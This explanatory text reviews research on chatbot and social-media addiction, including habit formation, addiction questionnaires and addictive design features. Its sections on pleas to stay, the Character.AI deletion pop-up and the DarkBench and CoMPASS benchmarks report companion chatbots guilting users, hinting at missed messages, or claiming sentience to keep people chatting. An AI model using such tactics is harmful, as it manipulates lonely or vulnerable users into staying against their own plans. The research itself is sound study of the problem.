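Psychiatrists accept that people can become addicted to an activity. The DSM-5, the American manual of mental disorders, includes gambling disorder, and the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its manual, the ICD-11. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its “addictive” nature* (2025), the psychologist Esther Rincón points out that neither manual lists addiction to social media or to the internet in general. Chatbot addiction is not an official diagnosis either.

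### Wanting, liking and habit

People can be driven to seek something (wanting) without getting pleasure from it (liking). The psychologists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated the two in experiments on rats. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food but still showed the usual facial signs of pleasure when they tasted sugar. Berridge and Robinson proposed that addictive drugs strengthen wanting while liking stays the same or fades, which would explain why some people crave a drug they no longer enjoy.

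The student may want the chatbot without much liking it if she longs for it all day and then finds the conversations dull. A month-long trial of relationship-seeking chatbots, covered in the section on loneliness, tested for this difference between wanting and liking. The man on the bus may not feel much of either, because a habit can continue without them.

Anderson and Wood (2020), in *Habits and the electronic herd*, explain how social media use becomes habitual. People first use a site because it rewards them, for instance with likes or news of friends. As they repeat the behaviour in the same circumstances, they begin to associate it with cues such as an alert, a time of day or a feeling of boredom. Eventually the cue alone brings the behaviour to mind, and their reasons for using the site matter less. In one experiment they describe, a message about the health risks of sugar convinced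 people, but those who habitually chose sugary drinks went on choosing them, while those without the habit acted on their new opinion.

Using a site often is related to using it out of habit, but the two are far from identical. Anderson and Wood asked people whether using a site was something they did "automatically" and "without thinking". The correlation between their answers and how often they posted was 0.46 for Twitter and 0.50 for Facebook, so frequency accounted for only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in automaticity. Anderson and Wood also found that a 2008 change to Facebook's design impeded posting only among frequent users, as would be expected if it had disrupted familiar cues.

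The man on the bus might be able to cut down just by moving the companion app off his home screen, but someone with a craving will go and look for it.

Forming a habit isn't manipulation in itself, since people also form habits of brushing their teeth and reading good newspapers. But a habit lets a product affect what people do without giving them a reason to do it, so it is harder to defend a company that deliberately builds one against its users' wishes.

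### How many Instagram users are addicted

Anderson and Wood later tested whether heavy users judge correctly whether they are addicted. They surveyed 380 American Instagram users with an average age of 44. According to Nature Asia's *Instagram users overestimate social media addiction* (2025), 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, and 5% agreed substantially. But only 2% had symptoms indicating a risk of addiction, such as cravings, withdrawal, or continued use despite harm.

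Two per cent of 380 is about eight people, so the true figure could easily be anywhere from 1% to 4%. Even 4% is far below 18%. Ahene adds in *Most Instagram users overestimate their addiction to social media* that participants used Instagram for an average of 10.5 hours a week. Those who used it more had stronger habits, but frequency alone didn't determine their risk of addiction.

News coverage may explain some of the overestimate. Anderson and Wood found 4,383 American news articles from a three-year period that used the phrase "social media addiction", and 50 that used "social media habit". People may learn from this coverage to call a habit an addiction, though the counts can't show that the articles changed anyone's mind.

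Their second study tested whether the label does harm. They divided 824 Instagram users into two groups and asked one group to reflect on their addiction to Instagram. Afterwards, that group reported feeling less in control of their use than the other group did, and they blamed both themselves and Instagram more for their overuse.

The experiment measured feelings immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether anyone went on to use Instagram more or gave up trying to use it less. The word "addiction" may not have caused the effect, because people reflecting on their addiction recall times they lost control, and that might make anyone feel less in control. Adding a third group asked to reflect on their Instagram *habit* would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the memories.

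The survey also can't show how common addiction is among teenagers. Natalia Martín-María, another psychologist quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, wants it repeated with people aged 12 to 30. Rincón says she and her colleagues see very serious cases among children and adolescents, including failure at school. Clinicians can see severe cases even if the rate among adults is only 2%, because they mostly meet people who are already in trouble.

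### How past use raises present use

Economists use "habit formation" more broadly than psychologists do, to mean that using something now increases later use, whether or not a cue triggers the behaviour. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) measured this effect in a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app recorded how long each person used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phone.

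The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of the apps over three weeks. During those weeks, this group used the apps 56 minutes a day (39%) less than the others. The difference was still 19 minutes a day in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day in the next three.

The model behind these figures treats past use as a stock that builds up and fades. If $x_t$ is minutes of use a day in three-week period $t$, and $s_t$ is the habit stock at the start of it, then

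$$s_{t+1} = \rho\,(s_t + x_t) \qquad\qquad x_t = k + \lambda s_t$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the stock and of new use that carries over to the next period, $\lambda$ is how strongly the stock raises use, and $k$ is everything else that affects use, including temptation. Allcott and colleagues estimated $\rho$ at 0.299 and $\lambda$ at 1.15. The table shows the effect of the payments over three periods.

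| Period | Reduction in habit stock | Reduction in use (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | None yet | 56 |
| First three weeks afterwards | 0.299 × 56 = 16.7 | 1.15 × 16.7 = 19 |
| Next three weeks | 0.299 × (16.7 + 19.3) = 10.8 | 1.15 × 10.8 = 12 |

In the last row, the stock is lower because some of the original reduction still carries over and because people used the apps less in the middle period. The model matches the measured reductions of 19 and 12 minutes, but the match doesn't test the model, because the researchers chose the two values to fit those figures. Something other than habit could also have produced the lasting effect. For instance, three weeks of using Facebook less might teach people that they don't miss it much.

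Participants predicted quite well how much lower their use would stay after the payments ended, but they hardly acted on this knowledge of their own habits. They learned about the payments three weeks in advance, so someone planning ahead would have started cutting down early to make the paid weeks easier. Their early reduction was only about 12% of what the model predicts for such a person.

### How much use people would rather avoid

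Allcott and colleagues measured self-control problems by giving a random 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits on each app. Using it was optional, and most versions made people wait before they could override a limit. Someone whose use already matched their wishes would gain nothing from it, but 78% of those who had the tool set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the end of the experiment. On average, people were willing to give up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

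The limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on the same phone, so people gained less than 22 minutes of free time a day.

Habit makes a self-control problem bigger, because unwanted use today adds to the habit stock, which leads to more use later, which adds to the stock again. With the values above, one extra minute a day caused by temptation eventually becomes nearly two, so 22 minutes would become about 43. Allcott and colleagues' estimate is higher, at 48 minutes or 31% of all use, partly because they start from the effect of the limits in the first three weeks, when it was larger.

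That 31% is a share of the time people spent, not of the people. In *Digital addiction*, a later summary for policymakers, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report that self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

In the same experiment, the payments and the limits both improved a combined measure of addiction symptoms, well-being and satisfaction with phone use. The improvement was two to three times as large among people who scored above the median for addiction symptoms at the start. Because the researchers assigned the treatments at random, the initial score counts as a moderator of their effects.

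*Digital Addiction* uses the economic definition of addiction, which requires habit formation and a self-control problem but no serious harm, so it doesn't show that participants were addicted in the psychiatric sense. People who received the payments reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.09 standard deviations, mostly because they could concentrate better. Changes in happiness, depression and anxiety were too small to distinguish from chance.

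The estimate of 31% also depends on assumptions, including that the limits removed all temptation. If some remained, the figure would be too low. On the other hand, the researchers used their surveys to guide people through setting limits, and suspect that simply offering the tool would have had less effect. They recruited participants through advertisements on Facebook and Instagram during the first months of the pandemic, before short videos were as common as they are now.

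This experiment and Anderson and Wood's survey both studied social media, so their figures should not be applied to chatbots. Unlike a feed, which never runs out, a conversation about a tax form ends when the form is done. A companion app may be closer to the feed, because a friendly conversation has no obvious end. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with chatbot users, paying some to chat less and offering others a limit. If people mainly wanted limits on companion apps rather than coding agents, that would be good evidence that the two kinds of use differ.

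The 2026 summary suggests distinguishing engaging features from addictive ones by whether people choosing in advance would want to keep them. People would rather be without an addictive feature, even though they use it when it is there. By this standard, the more a product's success depends on use that people tried in advance to prevent, the less it looks like ordinary influence.

### Turning addiction questionnaires into AI questionnaires

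Most research on AI addiction relies on questionnaires. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale*, describe one that other researchers adapted from the Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale. The Bergen scale has six items, one for each supposed component of addiction:

| Component | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts |
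| Mood modification | They use it to change how they feel |
| Tolerance | They need more of it for the same effect |
| Withdrawal | They feel bad when they can't do it |
| Conflict | It damages relationships, work or study |
| Relapse | They try to cut down and fail |

Replacing "social media" with "AI" can change what a questionnaire item measures. The Bergen scale measures salience by whether people spend "a lot of time thinking about or planning to use" social media. A programmer who divides a project among several agents spends hours planning to use AI as part of her job. She might also agree with an item about withdrawal, because she can't finish her work when the service is down.

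Chen and colleagues developed a dependence scale specifically for chatbots. They interviewed 31 Chinese students who considered themselves very dependent on AI, wrote 51 items and tested them on 547 other students. They kept 20 items, in four groups: uncontrollability, withdrawal symptoms, mood modification and negative impacts. Themes specific to chatbots also came up in the interviews, such as virtual intimacy and letting the chatbot do one's thinking. Neither became a separate group in the final scale, although the items on negative impacts include mental laziness. The four groups are therefore not specific to chatbots and could be used almost as well in a scale for gaming.

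In *LLM-D12*, Yankouskaya, Babiker and colleagues (2025) started from the view that dependence on a language model needn't be harmful and shouldn't be measured by symptoms of addiction. They surveyed 526 people in the UK who used a language model almost daily or depended on one significantly, and developed a 12-item scale with six items each for instrumental and relationship dependence. Instrumental dependence means relying on the model for decisions and tasks (e.g. "It is my go-to for assistance in decision-making"). Relationship dependence means treating it as a companion, for example by sharing details of one's private life.

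This separation is useful because the programmer would probably have a high instrumental score and a low relationship score, while the man who chats on the bus might have the reverse. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants averaged 3.9 for the item about decision-making but only 2.1 for one about having less need to talk to other people, so even frequent users mostly rejected the idea that AI was replacing their friends.

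Yankouskaya and colleagues dropped several questionnaire items that resembled symptoms of internet addiction, such as spending too much time, and they take this as a sign that dependence on AI is a new kind of behaviour. Their data suggest a simpler explanation, which is that items failed because of how they were worded. The first test of item quality eliminated seven of the original 26 items, all of them reverse-worded, meaning that people had to disagree to show dependence. Only one reverse-worded item survived.

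The item about time began as "I spend more time on LLM than originally planned". After a pilot test, the researchers reversed it to read "I spend exactly the time and have the conversations I need, without exceeding". People often misread reversed items or answer them inconsistently, so this one may have failed because of its wording. An item about losing track of time while using the model, which was not reversed, survived.

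### Consistent answers to the wrong question

A questionnaire is reliable if it gives consistent results. Researchers often measure this with Cronbach's alpha, which is usually between 0 and 1 and rises when people who agree with one item tend to agree with the others. Both AI scales have high alphas. They are about 0.9 for the four groups of items in Chen and colleagues' scale, and 0.84 and 0.91 for the two halves of LLM-D12.

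A questionnaire is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and a high alpha doesn't guarantee that. Near-duplicate items raise alpha, so ten versions of "Do you use AI a lot?" would have an excellent alpha without measuring addiction. Two of the six relationship items in LLM-D12 begin with "It helps me feel less alone", and they are the two most closely tied to the overall relationship score.

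Researchers usually test validity by checking whether scores correlate with other measures as expected. This can be circular, as it was with Oluwasanya's index of vulnerability to scams. Chen and colleagues found that scores for negative impacts correlated with difficulties in friendships (0.78) and in the family (0.79), but the items on negative impacts already ask about conflict in real-life relationships. Scores for uncontrollability, which overlap less with well-being, had almost no correlation with it (0.06), so students who felt that their AI use was out of control were no less satisfied with their lives on average.

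In *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026) reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use identified in a July 2025 search and found similar problems throughout the field. Some studies treated dependence and addiction as the same thing, while others described dependence as milder. Eight studies gave no definition.

Even when researchers defined what they were studying, they often measured something else. Eight studies examined emotional dependence on AI, but only three measured it with questions about an emotional bond. The others used questions about addiction. One scale added together answers to items such as these:

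- "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT";
- "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"; and
- "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information".

The first suggests a loss of control and the second an emotional bond, but the third may only mean that ChatGPT is useful. Three people with the same total score could therefore have quite different experiences. Another study, on Replika, borrowed seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction.

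The samples are narrow too. Twenty of the 37 studies involved university students, and 17 took place in China. Academic stress often appears as a cause of AI dependence, but that may be because researchers mostly studied students.

Most of the studies were also cross-sectional, meaning they questioned each person only once. In all four studies that examined depression, it was more common among people with higher scores for addictive AI use. As with loneliness and companion apps, this may only mean that troubled people use AI more, so it doesn't show that depressed people are more vulnerable to it.

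### What a cut-off does

Estimates of how many people are addicted can vary widely with the cut-off, the score above which researchers count someone as a case. In Allcott and colleagues' survey, 84% of participants often or always had at least one experience that the researchers classed as a sign of moderate addiction, such as checking the phone on waking. For signs of more severe addiction, the figure was 41%. Anderson and Wood's figure of 2% came from a much stricter standard and from different questions about a single app.

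Researchers normally choose a questionnaire's cut-off score by comparing people's scores with diagnoses made in clinical interviews. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity, the share of true cases that score above it, but reduces specificity, the share of other people who score below it. AI addiction has no agreed diagnosis to compare scores with. Yankouskaya and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows at what point supportive companionship becomes dependence.

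Chen and colleagues call dependence on AI among Chinese students "relatively high". The 687 students in their validation sample scored 3.83 on average, slightly above the midpoint of the scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Without a cut-off score, "high" means little, and the average can't show how many of the students had a problem.

As with OpenAI's estimates of psychosis, false alarms can outnumber true cases if addiction is rare. Suppose 2% of chatbot users are addicted, and a questionnaire has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, which would be impressive for a short questionnaire. Out of 10,000 users:

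| | Addicted | Not addicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the cut-off | 180 | 490 | 670 |
| Below the cut-off | 20 | 9,310 | 9,330 |
| **Total** | **200** | **9,800** | **10,000** |

The chance that someone above the cut-off is really addicted is

$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.90}{0.02 \times 0.90 + 0.98 \times 0.05} = \frac{180}{670} \approx 27\%$$

A researcher who simply counted everyone above the cut-off would report that 6.7% of users were addicted, more than three times the true figure.

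The same questionnaire would work much better in a clinic. If 30% of the patients who took it were addicted, about 89% of those scoring above the cut-off would be true cases. It could therefore help a psychiatrist decide whom to interview, even though it would be a poor way to estimate how many people in the country are addicted.

False positives also weaken research on who is at risk. If most people classified as addicted aren't, comparing them with everyone else will mainly reveal what makes people score highly, which may include having a job that requires AI.

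### The case for a separate disorder

The best argument for recognising AI addiction is its similarity to gambling and gaming addiction. Psychiatrists once used the term "addiction" only for drugs and alcohol, but they now accept that some people lose control of an activity and ruin their lives with it. If a student fails her degree because she can't stop talking to a chatbot, it seems arbitrary to deny her a diagnosis that she could have had for a video game. Recognising the disorder would also give researchers a shared definition and might make treatment easier to get.

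The argument for making dependence on AI a separate disorder is that chatbots do things older technologies don't. Dagnino and colleagues point out that a gambling machine doesn't adapt to a player's emotional state and the internet doesn't simulate empathy. A chatbot can agree with everything a person says and be available all night. Someone might gradually come to prefer it to other people without ever developing tolerance or withdrawal, and a questionnaire based on gaming would miss this. Chen and colleagues also regard dependence on AI as a specific form of technology addiction, and they emphasize that users hand over their thinking to the AI.

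Critics can accept most of this and still reject the conclusion that AI addiction is a separate disorder. A new product doesn't necessarily create a new disorder, and psychiatrists don't diagnose horse-racing addiction separately from slot-machine addiction. Dagnino and colleagues report that compulsive AI use correlates with internet and gaming addiction. This fits the view that some people have a general difficulty with self-control, which now extends to their use of AI. It could also mean that heavy internet users encounter more AI.

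The case for a separate disorder is also in tension with itself, because the more dependence on a chatbot differs from gambling, the weaker the reason for calling it an addiction. If the student goes without sleep because she loves the character she is talking to, her behaviour may have more in common with an unhappy romance. If the programmer can no longer write code without help, she has lost a skill, which is harmful but different from craving the tool. Dagnino and colleagues describe an experiment in which students seem to have lost skills in this way. Those who had been working with AI did worse at problem-solving and coding when it was no longer available.

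Critics also worry about treating ordinary behaviour as an illness. Dagnino and colleagues compare much so-called AI dependence to relying on a calculator. In their view, use becomes a problem when it causes real impairment, distress or a loss of control. Anderson and Wood's experiment suggests a further harm, since people who think of themselves as addicted may feel less able to change.

The critics have the stronger case for now. Some people do lose control of their AI use, and clinicians should take them seriously. But establishing a separate disorder would require evidence that a recognisable group of patients has lasting impairment, that depression or another condition doesn't explain it, and that the problem differs from other compulsive internet use in its course or treatment. One-off surveys of students can't provide that evidence. Researchers would need to interview people who seek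 help, follow them for a year or more, and compare them with equally heavy users who are doing well.

They would also have to distinguish withdrawal from inconvenience. Taking AI away from the programmer during a working week would make her irritable, but so would taking away her keyboard. A fairer test would be to take it away during a week's holiday, when she had no work to do. If she still felt restless and kept thinking about the agent, its usefulness alone would not explain why.

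## Design features that make it hard to stop

A student who talks to a chatbot until 3 a.m. has a self-control problem that the product may be making worse. A design feature is addictive if it leads people to use a product more than they would have chosen to beforehand, whether or not the designer intended this. It can do so by adding cues to use the product, removing natural stopping points, making rewards unpredictable or making it harder to leave.

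| Feature | What it does | Tendency it acts on | Evidence from AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Add cues | Habit | Audits of apps; the effect is assumed from social media |
| Endless content | Removes stopping points | Weak self-control | Users' own accounts |
| Varied replies | Make rewards unpredictable | Wanting | Little; the effect is assumed from gambling |
| Follow-up questions | Remove stopping points | Curiosity, politeness | Tests with simulated users |
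| Memory | Raises the cost of leaving | Attachment | Interviews and users' own accounts |
| Pleas to stay | Raise the cost of leaving | Curiosity, politeness | Randomised experiments |

### Cues, stopping points and rewards

A notification can prompt someone to open a companion app anywhere, whereas a habit of opening it when sitting down on the bus depends on being on a bus. Rauh and colleagues found that Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and that turning them off involved at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for switching notifications on. This kind of audit doesn't measure how people respond to these features, and the claim that notifications build a chatbot habit rests mainly on research into social media.

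Most activities have stopping points, such as the end of a chapter in a novel or a friend's need to go to bed. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), an interview study of people who use chatbots for emotional support, notes that therapists deliberately leave gaps between sessions so that patients can think and practise what they have learned. A companion character, however, never gets tired, and a user bored with one story can start another.

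Unpredictable rewards are the feature most often borrowed from gambling. If a slot machine pays out on exactly every tenth pull, someone who has just won knows that the next nine pulls will lose, so this is a good time to leave. If each pull instead has a 10% chance of paying, no moment is better for leaving than any other. A losing streak also doesn't show that the machine has stopped paying, since 20 pulls in a row will all lose about 12% of the time ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). Animals trained on unpredictable rewards keep responding for a long time after the rewards end.

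Linky has features that work this way, such as games in which users spend in-app currency to draw random cards, some rarer than others. Ordinary chatbot replies are a much less clear example. They vary in quality, and a user can often ask for another version in the hope of a better one, but most are at least passable, whereas most pulls on a slot machine lose. A company could test the comparison by giving some users a chatbot whose replies varied less in quality and seeing whether they found it easier to stop.

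Follow-up questions are harder to judge because some are necessary. A chatbot can't give good tax advice without asking where someone lives. *Asking Forever* (2026) therefore looks for "turn amplification", in which a conversation continues after the chatbot should have fully answered the original question. One AI model checks whether the answer is complete and writes the user's next message. This method can identify models that drag conversations out, but it can't show how long a person would stay, because a simulated user has no other demands on its time.

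### Pleas to stay

Leaving a conversation is socially awkward, and companion apps can exploit this. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues examined real conversations on three apps. They found that nearly a quarter of users said goodbye before leaving, and that users did so more often after longer conversations.

The researchers then audited six apps. A GPT model played the user for four messages, and then the researchers sent a goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", chosen at random from a list. They collected 200 replies from each app, 1,200 in all, and two people sorted the replies by tactic.

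| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | Suggests that the user is leaving too soon | 34% |
| Emotional neglect | Implies that the user's departure will hurt it | 21% |
| Pressure to respond | Presses the user with questions | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | Hints at something the user will miss | 16% |
| Restraint | Writes as if the user can't leave without permission | 13% |
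| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if nothing had happened | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics. Overall, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. That average excludes the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and produced no manipulative replies; including it would lower the figure to 31%. An earlier version of the paper gave 43%, which may be why the later version's discussion still refers to "nearly half". In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas said the number was much larger than the team had expected.

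Flourish shows that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them. The audit can't show whether the other companies wrote these tactics into their instructions or the models learned them in training. Rauh and colleagues also got mixed results when they told five characters that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged them not to go, while HiWaifu's made a mild appeal to guilt and then walked away.

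An audit can show how often apps send manipulative replies but not whether the replies work, so De Freitas and colleagues also ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In the first, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, built on GPT-4. The website then told them to say goodbye. Jessie sent either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones, and people could leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges, with the neutral reply made plainer, and rated how much they would want to stop using the app.

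| Reply to the goodbye | Extra seconds in the chat | Extra messages | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people longer. The often-quoted figure of up to 14 times more engagement comes from the fear-of-missing-out reply, in which Jessie said there was "one more thing" to say. The ratio is so large partly because people hardly ever answered the neutral goodbye. The tactic added between three and four messages and about 82 seconds. In an experiment with another 1,160 people, it worked equally well whether the earlier conversation had lasted five minutes or fifteen, so it evidently doesn't need a long relationship.

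Participants then rated how they had felt when they read Jessie's reply. People who got the fear-of-missing-out message stayed because it made them curious about something they didn't know. Across the tactics, anger also led people to write more but not to stay longer, which would fit with their sending a quick objection. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra use, though guilt might matter more to someone who has talked to the same character for a year.

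The finding about enjoyment matters because extra time that people enjoy could be the result of ordinary influence, and people did not enjoy much of this extra time. In 75% of 250 conversations in which someone answered a manipulative reply, the person repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the person was polite about it, and some reassured the chatbot or offered to come back later. A company would record all of these messages as engagement.

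The evidence about feelings is weaker than the evidence that the tactics work. People rated their feelings only after they had finished chatting, so those who had stayed may have inferred from staying that they were curious. They also hadn't chosen to leave, since the website told them to say goodbye when their paid time was up. Someone who needed to be elsewhere might have ignored Jessie altogether.

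Restraint, emotional neglect and pressure to respond all made people want to quit the app, mainly because they recognised these tactics as manipulative. People also found the fear-of-missing-out reply more manipulative than a neutral one, but it didn't make them want to quit, perhaps because its tone was friendly. This is worrying, because a company that dropped every tactic its users disliked would keep the one that held them longest. The fear-of-missing-out reply is also hard to defend as a service to the user, since Jessie could have put anything useful in the same message.

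Recognising a tactic may offer some protection. A 2026 summary of the research reports that curiosity was less likely to keep people chatting when they thought the chatbot was trying to manipulate them. One person interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* had learned about manipulative goodbyes and started moving away from apps that use them.

Affection may prolong a conversation well before the user tries to leave. In the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm, Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after other messages. They continued more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. But people who are already absorbed in a conversation are probably more likely to turn it romantic, so these figures don't show that the messages caused the longer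 conversations.

### What self-described addicts blame

Researchers can also look for addictive features by studying people who say they can't stop. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, a study led from the University of British Columbia and presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums. In all of them, people described their own addictive use of chatbots. The researchers identified three types:

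- escapist roleplay (125 entries), in which people become absorbed in fictional worlds they create with the chatbot;
- pseudosocial companion (86), in which they become attached to it as a friend or partner; and
- epistemic rabbit hole (13), in which they can't stop asking it questions.

The other 110 entries had no identified type. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 109 described preoccupation with the chatbot, 63 described it interfering with the rest of the writer's life, and 45 described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, and said that doing anything else made their chest hurt. People opened more chats at once or used the chatbot for more purposes, but few described needing more and more time to get the same effect.

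The table shows how many entries of each type blamed a particular feature. The totals count only entries that named at least one.

| Feature | Roleplay (48) | Companion (37) | Rabbit hole (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customisation | 22 | 8 | 2 |
| Limitless content | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| Agreeableness | 4 | 13 | 1 |
| Emotional manipulation through human-like design | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| Constant availability | 1 | 8 | 3 |
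| Several chats at once | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Instant replies | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Shen and colleagues call the common thread the "AI Genie", meaning that people get exactly what they want with almost no effort. This is almost the opposite of a slot machine, which keeps people playing because they don't know what they will get. Two of the researchers had earlier suggested that unpredictable replies and notifications might be addictive, but users blamed neither. These features may have little effect, or people may not notice the effect they have.

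A Character.AI pop-up is the clearest example of a feature that makes leaving harder. It warned people who tried to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared" and their memories together. The pop-up was part of the interface, so the company can't attribute it to something the model happened to learn. In UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the senior researcher, Dongwook Yoon, says that "deliberate design decisions" by some companies are contributing to addiction. The pop-up supports his claim, but customisation supports it less clearly, since people also use it to get the story they want.

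Shen and colleagues searched for posts about addiction, so their sample can't show how common it is. The posts also can't establish that it is a distinct condition. The people who wrote them already believed they were addicted, and the researchers coded much of what they described using the standard components of addiction, so a good match was likely. No psychiatrist examined them. The study also didn't compare them with contented users, who may customise their characters just as much. If contented users do, customisation might explain why people enjoy chatbots but not why some can't stop.

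The same caution applies to reports of what helped people cut down. Among the entries that rated a remedy, 13 of the 28 people who had simply tried to break the habit found it helpful, while 18 of the 19 who had turned to hobbies or to substitutes such as writing and gaming did. Such replacements seem sensible for people who miss making up stories. But people who took up a hobby and went straight back to the chatbot had less reason to post about it, so the figures may overstate how well replacements work.

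### How often models show these patterns

Researchers can't tell from Reddit posts which models are worst, so they have built benchmarks, standard tests they can run on many models. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 660 prompts to 14 models released between 2022 and 2024. Other AI models checked each reply for one of six "dark patterns". They found the pattern in 48% of replies on average, with rates ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

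That average covers very different behaviours, including a model's willingness to produce harmful text. The most relevant category is "user retention", which appeared in 77% of replies to the prompts written for it. It measured whether models fostered a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what they are, rather than whether they tried to stop people leaving, as the name suggests. A warm reply to a lonely user could count even if the chatbot then let them go. The researchers also designed the prompts to bring out each pattern, so 77% is not an estimate of how often the behaviour occurs in everyday use.

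DarkBench scores one reply at a time, but attachment develops over many. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 4 to play four users, including a widower and a student with a homework question, in 800 conversations of up to 12 turns. The user stayed businesslike in the control conversations, while in the others the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. Two AI judges scored every reply from 0 (keeps a boundary) to 3 (actively encourages the user). Among other things, they checked whether the chatbot expressed unprompted emotion, including distress when a session ended.

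The eight models tested were available free in April 2026. On the main judge's scores, Anthropic's two models averaged 0.14 and 0.26, OpenAI's about 0.4, Google's about 0.8, and xAI's 0.82 and 0.99. Models from the same company scored similarly regardless of size, which suggests that companies' training choices affect the scores and that companies could make different ones. When the user escalated in all three ways at once, six of the eight models became significantly more encouraging than in the control conversations.

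The ranking of the eight models is more reliable than their scores. The main judge was Claude Sonnet 4, which might favour other Anthropic models, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 ranked the eight in almost the same order. The highest score was 7.1 times the lowest with Claude as judge, but only 2.4 times with GPT-5.2. By GPT-5.2's scores, only four models became significantly more encouraging under the combined pressure.

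Both benchmarks measure how a model tends to behave, so their scores don't show whether users find it hard to stop. Users could happily leave a badly scoring model after ten minutes, or find a model with perfect boundaries interesting enough to stay up all night using it.

### A feature that people value and overuse

Memory is the hardest feature to classify because it helps users but also makes it harder for them to leave. A user whose companion remembers their divorce doesn't have to explain it again. Participants in *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) said this continuity made them feel "seen" or "heard", and some told their companions more than they had intended to. The more a companion remembers, the more a user loses by leaving, which is why Character.AI's pop-up was persuasive. Companies can also charge for memory. Paradot told a member of Rauh's team that it was creating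 memories, then showed an upgrade offer when that person tried to view them.

Memory doesn't necessarily increase use. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026) followed people for two weeks as they used an AI companion that remembered earlier sessions. They didn't use it more often in the second week, but they rated it slightly more helpful (5.14 on average, up from 4.94) and wrote less in each message. Some of these changes may be due to growing familiarity with the companion rather than its memory. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) contrasts welcome continuity with the unwanted return of old subjects, and argues that designers have to decide whether, when and how a companion should bring up the past.

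A test of harmful design would therefore have to measure more than time spent. Suppose researchers randomly gave people a companion with memory, one that pleads with them to stay, or one with neither feature. Each evening people would say how long they meant to chat, and at the end they would choose whether to keep the feature. The results might look like these invented ones:

| | Neither feature | Memory | Pleas to stay |
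|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes planned | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| Minutes spent | 22 | 32 | 32 |
| Would keep the feature | | 80% | 15% |

Chatbot memory and pleas to stay each add ten minutes to a conversation, so a company that measured only engagement would value them equally. But people whose chatbot had memory planned to stay longer and exceeded their plans by only two minutes. Those who heard pleas stayed twelve minutes longer than planned and would rather not have the pleas, so pleading is the harmful design here. A fourth group with both features would show whether pleas are more powerful when the chatbot can mention a shared past.

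Varying the strength of a feature would also help. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, researchers adjusted how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship. At the end, people could choose to say goodbye to it, and 44% did. A comparison of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions found no significant difference, partly because goodbyes were also common with the most distant chatbots. An experiment that only switched the feature on or off could have missed this pattern.

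Planned use isn't a perfect standard, because people's plans can change with their habits. Someone who has chatted for two hours every night since spring may sincerely plan to do it again, so researchers would also need to track sleep and time with friends for several months. They would need to look beyond the average too, because even if 80% of people are glad that a companion remembers past chats, its memory may keep some of the others from leaving. Those people might be better off with a companion that let them turn memory off, or take a copy of what it remembers when they leave.

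## Loneliness and emotional attachment

Pleas and pop-ups make a companion app harder to leave, but some people would stay anyway because they are fond of the character. Psychologists disagree about whether this fondness is attachment, and studies conflict on whether using chatbots leaves people more or less lonely.

### What attachment means

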